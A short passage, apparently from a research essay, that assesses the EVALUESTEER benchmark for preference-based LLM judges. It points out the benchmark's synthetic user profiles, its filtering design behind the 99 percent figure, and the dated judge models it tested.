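These models weren't trained on the profiles, so EVALUESTEER tests adaptation to new contexts more directly than the ArmoRM and PrefMoE experiments do. But its users are synthetic, and it tests choices between finished responses without training a policy. The 99 percent figure also partly reflects the design, because Ghate and colleagues kept only conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly when it saw just the relevant statements. The judges they tested, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are now well behind the best models, which may be much better at finding the relevant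 lines in a long profile.
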